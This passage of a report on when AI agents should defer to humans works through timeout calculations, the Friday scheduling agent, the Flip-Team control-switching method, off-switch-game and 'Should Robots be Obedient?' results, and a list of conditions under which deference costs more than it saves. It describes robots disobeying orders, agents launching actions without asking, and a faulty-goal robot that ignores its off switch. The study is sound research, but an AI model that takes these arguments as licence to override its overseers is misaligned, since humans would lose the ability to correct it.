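In an invented example, the human's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 6. The human takes 10 seconds to answer on average, so r is 0.1. The wait cost is 0.01t² points, which comes to 1 point after 10 seconds, 4 after 20 and 9 after 30. The left side of the rule is 0.1 × (10 − 6), or 0.4 points a second. The wait cost rises at 0.02t points a second, which reaches 0.4 after 20 seconds. The agent should therefore ask, wait up to 20 seconds, and act on its own if the human hasn't answered.

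An agent that acts at once scores 6. If it waits without limit, it always gets the human's 10-point decision, but the delay subtracts 2 points on average, so it scores 8.0. That average loss is twice the loss from a typical 10-second wait because a few very long waits account for most of it. If the agent waits up to 20 seconds before acting alone, the human answers in time in 86 per cent of cases. Across all cases, the decision is worth 9.46 points on average and the delay subtracts 1.19, for a score of 8.27.

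Most of the benefit in this example comes from asking the human, and the timeout adds only 0.27 points. The timeout matters much more if the human is overloaded and takes 20 seconds to answer on average. Then r falls to 0.05 and the left side of the rule falls to 0.2, so the best timeout is 10 seconds.

| How long the agent waits | Score if answers take 10 seconds on average | Score if they take 20 seconds on average |
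|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 seconds | 7.39 | 6.67 |
| 10 seconds | 8.00 | **6.85** |
| 20 seconds | **8.27** | 6.41 |
| 40 seconds | 8.11 | 4.71 |
| Without limit | 8.00 | 2.00 |

Under the rule, the wingman should wait less time for a slow lead, because each extra second of waiting is now half as likely to bring an answer and does just as much harm as before. With an overloaded lead, waiting without limit is far worse than never asking. Keeping the old 20-second timeout is still better than acting at once, but only by 0.41 points.

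These scores don't include a penalty for interrupting the human. With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should still ask the prompt lead, which gains 2.27 points before the penalty, but not the overloaded lead, which gains only 0.85. So overload can change whether the agent should ask as well as how long it should wait.

A lead also takes longer to answer when several wingmen ask at once, as the fan-out estimates showed, and the example doesn't account for this. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each decision separately, although passing many decisions to one person makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If every wingman sets its timeout as though it were the only one asking, they will all wait too long.

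### When the simple rule misleads

A timeout is useful when delay becomes more harmful as it goes on, or when a reply becomes less likely. If every second of delay does the same harm, W′(t) is constant, so an agent that is right to wait now will still be right to wait a second later, and so on indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues also conclude that in this case the agent should either act at once or leave the decision with the human for good, even if the total harm from waiting could become high.

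Replies do become less likely as the wait goes on if the human might not be there. Suppose that in the first example there is a one-in-five chance that the lead is away and will never answer. The agent's confidence that the lead is there starts at 80 per cent and drops to 35 per cent after 20 seconds of silence, because a lead who was present would probably have answered by then. The best timeout therefore falls from 20 seconds to about 11.

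The opposite problem arises at the start of a wait, because nobody can answer instantly. Suppose no answer can arrive in the first five seconds, and answers then take another five seconds on average, so the overall average is still 10 seconds. Because r is zero at first, an agent that applied the rule second by second would give up immediately and score 6. If it waited until the best stopping point, it would score 8.75. The rule covers only the next moment, so an agent should use the full formula whenever the chance of an answer is about to rise.

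According to the full formula, the drone over the flooded valley should not have waited at all, because it had no chance of getting an answer in time.

Scerri and colleagues assume that the wait cost stops rising at some deadline, because by then the delay has done all the harm it can. For instance, once everyone has given up on a meeting and gone back to their desks, waiting longer for the user's view on when to hold it does no further harm. This is a reason to leave the decision with the human after the deadline, as long as the decision is still worth making.

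### Buying time

The D in HDA reduces the penalty for waiting for a while. In Scerri and colleagues' model, the agent takes a fixed penalty, and from then on the penalty for waiting grows as if the clock had been set back by a certain amount. For example, postponing a meeting by 15 minutes gives the user 15 more minutes to answer before the other attendees are left waiting.

In the invented example, an agent that has waited 20 seconds has lost 4 points by waiting and is about to make its own decision, worth 6 points. If it could set the clock back 20 seconds, it would face the original problem again, which is worth 8.27 points. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.27 points for the extension. With the overloaded lead, the agent would stop waiting after 10 seconds, and setting the clock back to zero would be worth only 0.85 points.

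Extra time also helps little when the lead nearly always answers quickly, because the agent will rarely need it. Scerri and colleagues likewise calculated that gaining extra time was most useful when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

The arithmetic also helps to explain the meeting that moved almost 50 times. After one extension, the agent in the example is back where it started, so if the penalty for extending hasn't changed, another extension will be worthwhile 20 seconds later. Scerri and colleagues show that for any number of extensions, there is some situation in which that many is best. In an office, though, each postponement annoys people more than the last, so the penalty should rise each time, but Friday's learned rule did not include the penalty at all.

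A drone could gain time by circling over a safe spot, though this uses fuel. It cannot do so when geese are six seconds ahead, so an escalation rule that relies on extending the deadline needs a different plan for emergencies.

An agent may also be able to improve its own decision while it waits, which makes the human's silence less of a problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a software agent that can keep searching for an answer after sending its question to an unavailable person. Another search is worthwhile if its cost is less than its chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the cost of the human's answer plus the cost of the expected wait. In one worked example, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed, then just wait.

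### Seven months with the revised Friday

For the real office, Scerri and colleagues needed a method that could change its plan when circumstances changed, so they used a Markov decision process. This lists the situations an agent might be in, the actions open to it in each, and the probabilities of what will happen next. A standard algorithm works out the best action for every situation. A single meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left and the user's location. Friday could ask a user who was in the office, wait, and then postpone the meeting if the user left the building without answering.

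The researchers penalized Friday for the trouble of contacting the user, more heavily for a mobile phone than for a dialog box. They also penalized postponing a meeting, and set the penalty for the fourth postponement so high that Friday would never make one.

Scerri and colleagues also used the simpler formulas to predict which strategies would do best. Some of the results are below, where higher scores are better.

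| Meeting | Where the user is | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user takes an active part | Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user takes an active part | Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user mostly listens | Office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user mostly listens | Away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

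The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the wait cost grows exponentially, so the order of the strategies is more informative than the size of the numbers, which shouldn't be taken literally. Waiting without limit is the worst choice in every row. Asking with a time limit is much better than deciding alone when the user is likely to answer soon, but no better in the last row, where the meeting is large and the user is hard to reach. Buying time makes little difference when the user is in the office and lowers the score when the user is away.

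These predictions broadly matched what the revised Friday did. Friday often postponed a meeting first to gain time, which the simpler formulas did not predict, but its plans ended with it making the decision if the user stayed silent.

About ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the revised agents never repeated the first version's serious mistakes. The agents' remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

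That is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one office, and some of the users had built the system. Some people also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later article on what went wrong in the project, lists privacy and office social norms among its main lessons, alongside the question of when agents should act alone.

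The researchers varied how much harm a delay would do to Friday's colleagues. As the harm increased, the number of situations in which Friday planned to ask its user rose and then fell. When delays did little harm, Friday's mistakes did little harm too, so it acted alone. When delays did great harm, it acted alone again to avoid the risk of getting no reply, even though its own decisions were now poor. Raising the stakes can therefore make an agent ask less often, if the harm comes from delay. An organisation that wants its agents to consult people about important matters cannot assume that agents weighing these harms will do so.

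Users could deal with this by imposing limits. A user might forbid Friday from moving any meeting to lunchtime, or require it to ask during the last five minutes before a meeting, whatever the calculation recommended. Friday then chose the best-scoring plan only among the plans the limits allowed. When the researchers combined ten limits from different users, these ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations but still left Friday with many decisions to make.

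A lead could use similar limits to keep a wingman from making certain decisions itself. But a wingman that has to ask may get no answer, which was the original problem, so the requirement to ask also needs a fallback for when no answer comes.

A simple timeout was good enough for one of Friday's tasks, which was deciding when to stop waiting for more bids in the auctions that chose presenters for the group's research meetings. Circumstances hardly changed from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the full calculation with three lines of code for an H(T)A strategy and tested it on records of three past auctions. The two methods closed the auctions at similar times, with 25 and 26 per cent of the available time left in one auction, 14 and 20 per cent in another, and 29 and 23 per cent in the last. A fixed timeout can therefore work well where the human's response time and the harm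 caused by delay are stable. The five-minute rule failed for meetings because both varied so much.

Someone has to supply the numbers for all of these calculations. Response times are fairly easy to measure. It is harder to estimate how much better a human's decision is than an agent's, or to put that difference on the same scale as ten minutes of a colleague's time. Scerri and colleagues found that small changes to the costs they had chosen made little difference to Friday's plans, but that in other ranges small changes made a large difference. They also assumed that a user who answered was always right. An agent could instead try to learn from experience when a person's judgement is better than its own, an approach called learned deferral.

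### Passing control back and forth

When a human lead and an AI wingman share control of a moving aircraft, control may pass between them several times in a few seconds. At each handover, the human has to turn their attention to the aircraft and work out what it is doing, and the handover itself may be risky.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose Flip-Team, a method for deciding when to switch control between a human and an AI. The human and AI share the goal of minimizing the total cost, which includes the aircraft's distance from where it should be, the cost of having each party in control, and the cost of switching. The human's part in a switch costs h and the AI's part costs a.

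The AI can take control from the human only if both agree. The human can take control from the AI without its agreement, but this works only with probability p, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the human's override propensity. It measures how likely the human is to use the right to step in, and may be low because the human is tired, busy or too trusting.

Suppose the AI has control and a human takeover would reduce future costs by a certain amount, called the saving. There are then three sensible options:

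| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The AI keeps control | 0 |
| The human overrides alone | p × saving − h |
| Both agree to a handover | saving − h − a |

An override by the human alone is better than doing nothing if the saving is at least h/p. It is better than an agreed handover if the saving is no more than a/(1 − p), because above that level it is worth paying a to make the switch certain. Both conditions can hold only if h/p is no greater than a/(1 − p), which means that

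p ≥ h/(h + a)

With h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, the threshold for p is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the human should override alone when the saving is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and agree a handover with the AI when the saving is larger. If p is 0.3, overriding alone is never the best choice. The human may still need to take over, but the AI should offer control instead of waiting for the human to seize it.

This gives a wingman's designer a reason to measure how often leads step in. If p is below the threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the human or making it easier to switch. If p is consistently well above the threshold, the human may be intervening too much. They propose estimating p by counting how often the human overrides the AI when given the chance.

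That estimate could mislead, since a lead who rarely overrides may be inattentive or may be watching a wingman that is flying well. A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), uses the same mathematics but defines p as the probability that an attempted override succeeds. The distinction matters because an alert may help an inattentive lead but won't help one whose override button works too slowly.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method in a simulation of a small drone descending to a set altitude. They ran it 1,000 times from different starting points and compared the costs of four ways of assigning control, where lower is better.

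| Method | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| AI always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the tracking error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was about 6 per cent lower than with the human always in control and 11 per cent lower than with the AI always in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match these results.

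The last row is the most useful warning for anyone writing an escalation rule, because calling in the human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target did worse than leaving either party in control throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches. But this method switched only about half as often as Flip-Team, so the number of switches can't be the whole explanation. The timing may matter more, because the simulation penalizes a switch more when the drone is further from its target. A rule that waits for a large error before calling the human will tend to switch when the penalty is high.

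The published switching rule can give the wrong result when p is low. Suppose p is 0.3 and the saving is 0.4. An agreed handover would carry a penalty of 0.5, so the AI should keep control. The rule still requires a handover, because the proof compares a handover with a lone override but not with leaving the AI in control. The simulated human also attempts a lone override at the start of the descent, although p is 0.3, below the threshold of 0.6. Comparing all three options each time would correct both errors.

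A larger limitation is that these tests simulated the human's flying with a formula. The researchers fixed p in advance at 0.3 for the start of the descent, 0.7 for the middle and 0.4 for the end. The whole descent lasted three seconds. The pilot over the flooded valley needed four and a half seconds just to notice a request and understand the situation, so a real lead could not have taken part in the way the simulation assumes.

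In the companion paper's example of keeping a car in its lane, the benefit over leaving the human in control was only about 1 per cent. *Shared Autonomy*, a later demonstration by Banik and Hovakimyan, describes a version that learns the costs from experience and allows the human's goals to differ somewhat from the AI's. Its results are preliminary, and the method still needs tests with real people, whose reaction times and lapses of attention will not follow a preset schedule.

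## When following the human makes the outcome worse

People sometimes give wrong orders, especially in a hurry. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, after one crew followed a controller's order instead of its cockpit computer's instruction. Scerri and colleagues assumed in their calculations that a user who answered was always right. An AI wingman that has worked with a lead for long enough may be able to recognise an order that doesn't fit the lead's goal. It then needs a way to decide whether to follow the order.

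### A robot that infers the goal

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who supervises a robot through a series of tasks. In each round the human gives an order and the robot either follows it or does something else. Both receive the same reward, a weighted sum of features of the robot's action. For a survey drone, these features might be the fuel it uses, the ground it covers and its distance from people. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

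The human in the model makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to

exp(value of the action / β)

where β measures how erratic the human is. With β at 2, a human choosing between two actions orders the better one 73 per cent of the time if they differ by 2 points, and 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 10. As β approaches zero, the human becomes perfectly rational and always gives the best order.

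Milli and colleagues then define two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following the order:

autonomy advantage = average of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

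The best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. After each order, the best robot considers every goal the human might have, weights each by how well it fits all the orders so far, and picks the action with the highest average reward. The ordered action is always an option, so the robot picks either that action or one with a higher expected reward. It can still do worse by chance on a particular occasion.

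This robot always obeys a perfectly rational human, because the latest order is the best action under every goal that fits the orders so far. If the human sometimes errs, the robot will eventually learn enough to recognise some orders as mistakes and stop following them.

In an invented example, a drone flies a survey every day by either a river route or a ridge route. One suits the pilot's goal and earns 10 points, and the other earns nothing. At first the drone considers both equally likely to be right. Each day the pilot has an 80 per cent chance of ordering the right route, regardless of what they ordered on other days.

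On the first day the order is the drone's only evidence, so it obeys. By the third day it can compare orders, and it ignores the third if the first two agree with each other but not with it. This happens 16 per cent of the time. In 12.8 per cent of all cases the third order was the mistake, and the drone gains 10 points by ignoring it. In 3.2 per cent the pilot was wrong on both earlier days, and the drone loses 10 points. The autonomy advantage is therefore (0.128 − 0.032) × 10, or 0.96 points.

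| Day | Obedience | Average score if the drone always obeys | Average score if it infers the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.00 | 8.96 |
| 5 | 81% | 8.00 | 9.42 |
| In the long run | 80% | 8.00 | 10.00 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. The robot's obedience falls until it matches the share of orders that are right, and its autonomy advantage rises to the largest possible value. The robot eventually gains more from autonomy when the human is more erratic, but this takes longer because each order is weaker evidence of the goal.

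The drone's advantage depends on the pilot's mistakes being independent of one another. A pilot who misreads the same map every morning will keep giving the same wrong order, and each repetition will increase the drone's confidence in the wrong route.

### Reasons the robot doesn't know about

The strongest objection to this robot comes from the same paper. The proof assumes that the robot's list of features includes everything the human cares about, but a real robot's list probably won't.

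Suppose the drone has learned for certain that the river route is normally right. On some days parachutists jump over the river. The pilot hears about them on the radio and orders the ridge route. The drone's model has no feature for parachutists and can only account for the order as another mistake by the pilot, so the drone flies along the river.

If flying among the parachutists scores −50, the drone loses 50 points on each day they jump compared with an obedient drone, which would score 0 on the ridge route. On every other day it gains an average of 2 points by ignoring the pilot's real mistakes. The two drones score the same on average if the parachutists jump on one day in 26. If they jump more often, the obedient drone is better, even though one in five of the pilot's orders on ordinary days is wrong.

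Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the robot chose among ten actions. Robots whose models left out features disobeyed too much, and could do worse than if they had obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. Additional features give the robot more ways to explain a strange order, so a designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should include it.

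The robot can also check its own model. For any single order, some set of weights would nearly always make that order the best choice. If the robot often can't find one, its model is probably missing something. Milli and colleagues tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders, ran this check on them, and kept obeying if the model failed. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

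### Why uncertainty is a reason to ask

The robot in this model hears the order before it decides what to do, whereas a wingman in approval mode gives up the decision before it knows the human's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses that choice. A robot doesn't know how much an action is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being switched off has a value of zero.

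A rational human approves the action if its value is positive and stops it if its value is negative. If the robot waits for the human's decision, it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Waiting therefore can't be worse on average than acting, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good, though a robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting.

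*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a hotel booking to show how fragile the result is. A software assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 points to Alice in one version and between −10 and 90 in the other, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Rob's estimate | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Alice's error rate above which asking is worse |
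|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

When Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, asking her adds only half a point, because it rarely prevents a bad booking and the bad bookings aren't very bad. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are wrong or misheard, the good bookings lost outweigh that half point. Neth gives the 1.2 per cent figure, and the same calculation produces the 31 per cent in the first row.

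Rob is right to book without asking in that case if Rob's estimate is well founded. But the off-switch argument was appealing because designers wouldn't need to specify people's goals correctly, since an uncertain machine would let people correct it. Neth points out that once people can err, whether the machine lets them correct it depends on its initial estimate, which may be just as hard to get right as the goals.

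Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. Suppose Alice's error rate is 2 per cent. If Rob hears her answer and then does whatever seems best, he will book no matter what she says, so the result is worth 40 points. If he must follow her answer, the result is worth slightly less. Listening therefore does no harm in this case, but it gives Alice no control.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, using the same kind of erratic human as Milli and colleagues. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, later found an exact threshold for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve. The robot should wait for the human if

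size of the expected value ≤ (standard deviation)² / 2β

If the standard deviation is 4 points and β is 2, the robot should ask about any action it expects to be worth up to 4 points. If pressure makes the human twice as erratic, β rises to 4 and the limit falls to 2 points. Designers could raise the limit by making the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful to its owner, particularly when it has many possible actions.

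### Private information, faulty goals and groups

Even a human who never errs can be the wrong one to decide if the machine knows something the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

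| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. The pair does better, averaging 1.75 points, if the assistant runs older code without asking, since that loses at most 1 point, and asks only about newer code, which might crash the computer.

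If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can share everything it knows, the other can safely make all the decisions. But when communication is only partial, sharing a little more information can make the assistant defer less often. This happens in some of their examples because the extra information allows a better plan that involves acting alone.

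A fault in the machine's own goal is a more serious problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in one robot in ten. In half of those cases, the robot does 50 points of damage whatever the human orders. The average loss is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the robot can earn at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot calculates whether to obey it, because that calculation uses the faulty goal. If engineers instead hard-wire the robot to stop on command, the human can secure an average of 0.9 points. Even this fails if the robot can take a path on which nobody has a chance to stop it.

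Carey's example is a good reason to have the wingman obey at least one command regardless of its own judgement. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further and ranks deference strictly above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The same deference that lets the lead stop a wingman whose goal is wrong would also make the wingman follow the lead's mistaken orders.

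Wingmen that defer when tested alone may also stop deferring in a group. Agrawal and colleagues describe two software agents that each control one advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 points and the other's to lose 0.48. If the other campaign is off, asking the manager is worth 0.49 points and launching without asking is worth 0.48, so each agent asks. If both campaigns can run, they share a budget, and the manager might run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to do badly. Each agent does better by launching first, so neither asks.

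This doesn't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. That may be nearly true for two drones surveying different valleys, but it isn't for two drones sharing airspace, so an air force would have to test their deference with both in the air.

Freedman and Gleave add in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that asking takes up the human's time. A household robot that requested permission before picking up each mug would be useless. Bundling many small steps into one plan reduces the number of requests, but long plans are harder to judge, so people will make more mistakes about them. A pilot is therefore likely to miss more when approving a broad directive for the next three minutes than when approving a single turn.

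### Accuracy and reliance under time pressure

In practice, the human's chance of making a mistake depends on how long they have to think, which these models leave out. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. According to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), time pressure affected performance whether or not people had an automated aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

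Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft studied a task closer to a lead's work in *Can Increased Automation Transparency Mitigate the Effects of Time Pressure on Automation Use?* (2024). Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and could accept or reject a computer's advice. They caught fewer of the computer's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25.

Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds to choose and with or without advice from an AI. An attack was clearly right in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, attacking would put civilians or infrastructure at risk, but holding back might endanger allied troops.

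The researchers expected that people in a hurry would lean more on the AI and that this would change their decisions. The results don't show that. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clear-cut attack scenarios, 2 per cent of the clear-cut opposite ones and 60 per cent of the dilemmas, and the paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these rates. What changed was how responsible people felt, on a scale from −100 to 100:

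| Condition | Average rating of own responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

The differences are small but statistically significant. They matter for a lead who has to answer for the task, but they aren't evidence of over-reliance, because a person can feel less responsible and still make the same decisions. An experiment that measures over-reliance has to include wrong advice and count how often people follow it. The paper doesn't report how accurate the AI's advice was.

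Mistakes made under pressure also tend to differ from those in the models. Alice's errors were random, so she blocked good bookings and approved bad ones at the same rate. A hurried lead who follows the AI's advice makes few mistakes when the AI is right and many when it is wrong, and so rarely blocks good actions but also prevents few disasters. If the lead approves everything, approval mode produces the same actions as full delegation, but later.

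Experience can reduce the harm that time pressure does to human decisions. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) review research on human-agent teams. They conclude that people under time pressure may decide on less evidence, but that experts often have rules of thumb that still work well. Results from laboratory volunteers may therefore overstate the errors of a trained pilot doing familiar work. Those results are a better guide to what the pilot will do in a situation that training didn't cover.

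### Taking back control

People need more time to take over from automation than to approve or reject a proposal. Most of the evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take the wheel. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles an hour and take over when signalled, in non-emergency conditions. Drivers who had been watching the road typically took about 4.5 seconds, with a range of about 2 to 26 seconds. Those who had been reading typically took about 6 seconds, with a range of about 3 to 21 seconds.

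Drivers can take over more quickly in an emergency. In earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, they took about three seconds on average. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally worse.

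Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they are in control. Natasha Merat and colleagues, in *Transition to Manual* (2014), found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to become stable after the automation switched off. An escalation rule based only on the time until the human's first response will therefore underestimate how long the human needs before they can do the job well.

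A drone's lead usually gives an order instead of steering, which is less demanding than what these drivers had to do. But a driver sits in the vehicle and can look up at the road, while the lead has to work out the drone's situation from a display, possibly while flying another aircraft. The range of times in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment is probably a better guide than the averages. A time budget of six seconds would have been too short for about half of the drivers who were reading.

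### When human and AI together do worse than one alone

A lead and a wingman could still make better decisions together than either would alone, if each caught the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this in 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

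On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For dividing authority, it matters more which of them was better alone. Adding the AI helped when people were better, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better.

Two of the experiments show the split clearly:

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together |
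|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's answer. The people judging hotel reviews were little better than chance, so when they disagreed with the AI, they were usually wrong. They still did much better with the AI than they would have done alone. An organisation that only compares its staff with and without AI would count the hotel result as a success and miss that human involvement had lowered accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent.

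These results can't settle how much authority a wingman should have, because most of the tasks didn't have to be done within seconds and a wrong answer harmed nobody. AI systems have also improved a great deal since June 2023. The AI is now likely to be better than the human at more tasks, so losses like the one with the hotel reviews may have become more common.

Whether an AI's assessment helps a human depends on the AI's confidence as well as its accuracy. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a study of radiologists who used an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average, it didn't improve their accuracy. Its assessments helped when it was confident, but when it was uncertain, the radiologists did worse than with no assessment. This is a problem for any escalation rule that passes on only the cases the AI is unsure about, because those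 are the cases in which showing the human its estimate does harm. A wingman might do better to send the lead the evidence without its own guess.

People might learn to use a wingman's advice better, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such learning is the key to making human–AI combinations work. This learning requires feedback that people can interpret. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval game in which players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision and advice from two AI agents, one for attack and one for defence, but received the final score only after up to seven decisions. The 26 players analysed changed their approach more after bad results than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong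 agent and corrected decisions that had little to do with the failure. A pilot with several wingmen could easily make the same mistakes after a mission.

### When to defer

The models and experiments suggest a simple test for approval mode. Asking the lead is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it blocks plus the wait cost:

share of proposals that are wrong × share of these the lead stops × harm from each
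\> share that are right × share of these the lead blocks × benefit from each + wait cost

For Alice's hotel with no penalty for waiting, this gives the same 1.2 per cent limit that Neth found. It is also easier to use than a single figure for the lead's decision quality, because a simulator can measure the lead's two error rates separately.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a wingman's proposals are wrong and would each do 100 points of harm, while the rest would each do 10 points of good. An unhurried lead stops 80 per cent of the wrong proposals and blocks 5 per cent of the right ones. Asking the lead then prevents 4 points of harm per proposal and loses about 0.5 points of benefit, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less than 3.5 points of harm. If a hurried lead stops only 30 per cent of the wrong proposals and blocks 15 per cent of the right ones, asking prevents 1.5 points of harm and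 loses about 1.4 points of benefit, so almost any harm from the delay would make asking worse than not asking.

Deference is likely to cost more than it saves if tests show that:

- the lead's answers usually arrive too late to be carried out;
- in the time available, the lead stops wrong proposals hardly more often than right ones;
- the wingman is more accurate than the lead on the same cases, and also more accurate than the two together;
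- the lead has to take over manually, and the time budget is shorter than the time slow responders need to regain stable control;
- the orders that the wingman would have ignored turn out, on later review, to have been mistakes, including in situations its designers did not foresee.

It remains the safer choice if tests show that:

- the lead often knows something relevant that the wingman doesn't, and can use it in time;
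- the wingman's model often can't explain the lead's orders as sensible choices;
- the wingman is wrong more often than its stated confidence implies;
- a wrong action would do so much harm, or harm so hard to undo, that stopping even a few of them outweighs all the good actions the lead would block;
- the wingman can hold or do nothing safely for as long as the lead normally takes to answer.

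## Letting the machine take control at the last moment: ground collision avoidance

A fighter pilot who passes out in a hard turn can't respond, so waiting for the pilot's decision would end in a crash. In that situation, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another aircraft, kept calling "Two recover." It was less than four seconds from the ground when the collision avoidance software rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb.

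A louder warning would not have helped, because a pilot who blacks out in this way is incapacitated for about 28 seconds in total, according to research cited by Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*. Warnings do help pilots who are only distracted. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, reports that the Navy credited its terrain warnings with six saves by October 2014 and a statistically significant fall in F-18 crashes. But by 2006, decades of training and warnings had produced no statistically significant change in the rate at which fighter pilots across the US military flew sound aircraft into the ground.

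### From prediction to handback

The clearest public descriptions of the sequence are the briefing *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) and *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by an Aviation Week writer who flew in the back seat of the test aircraft in 1998.

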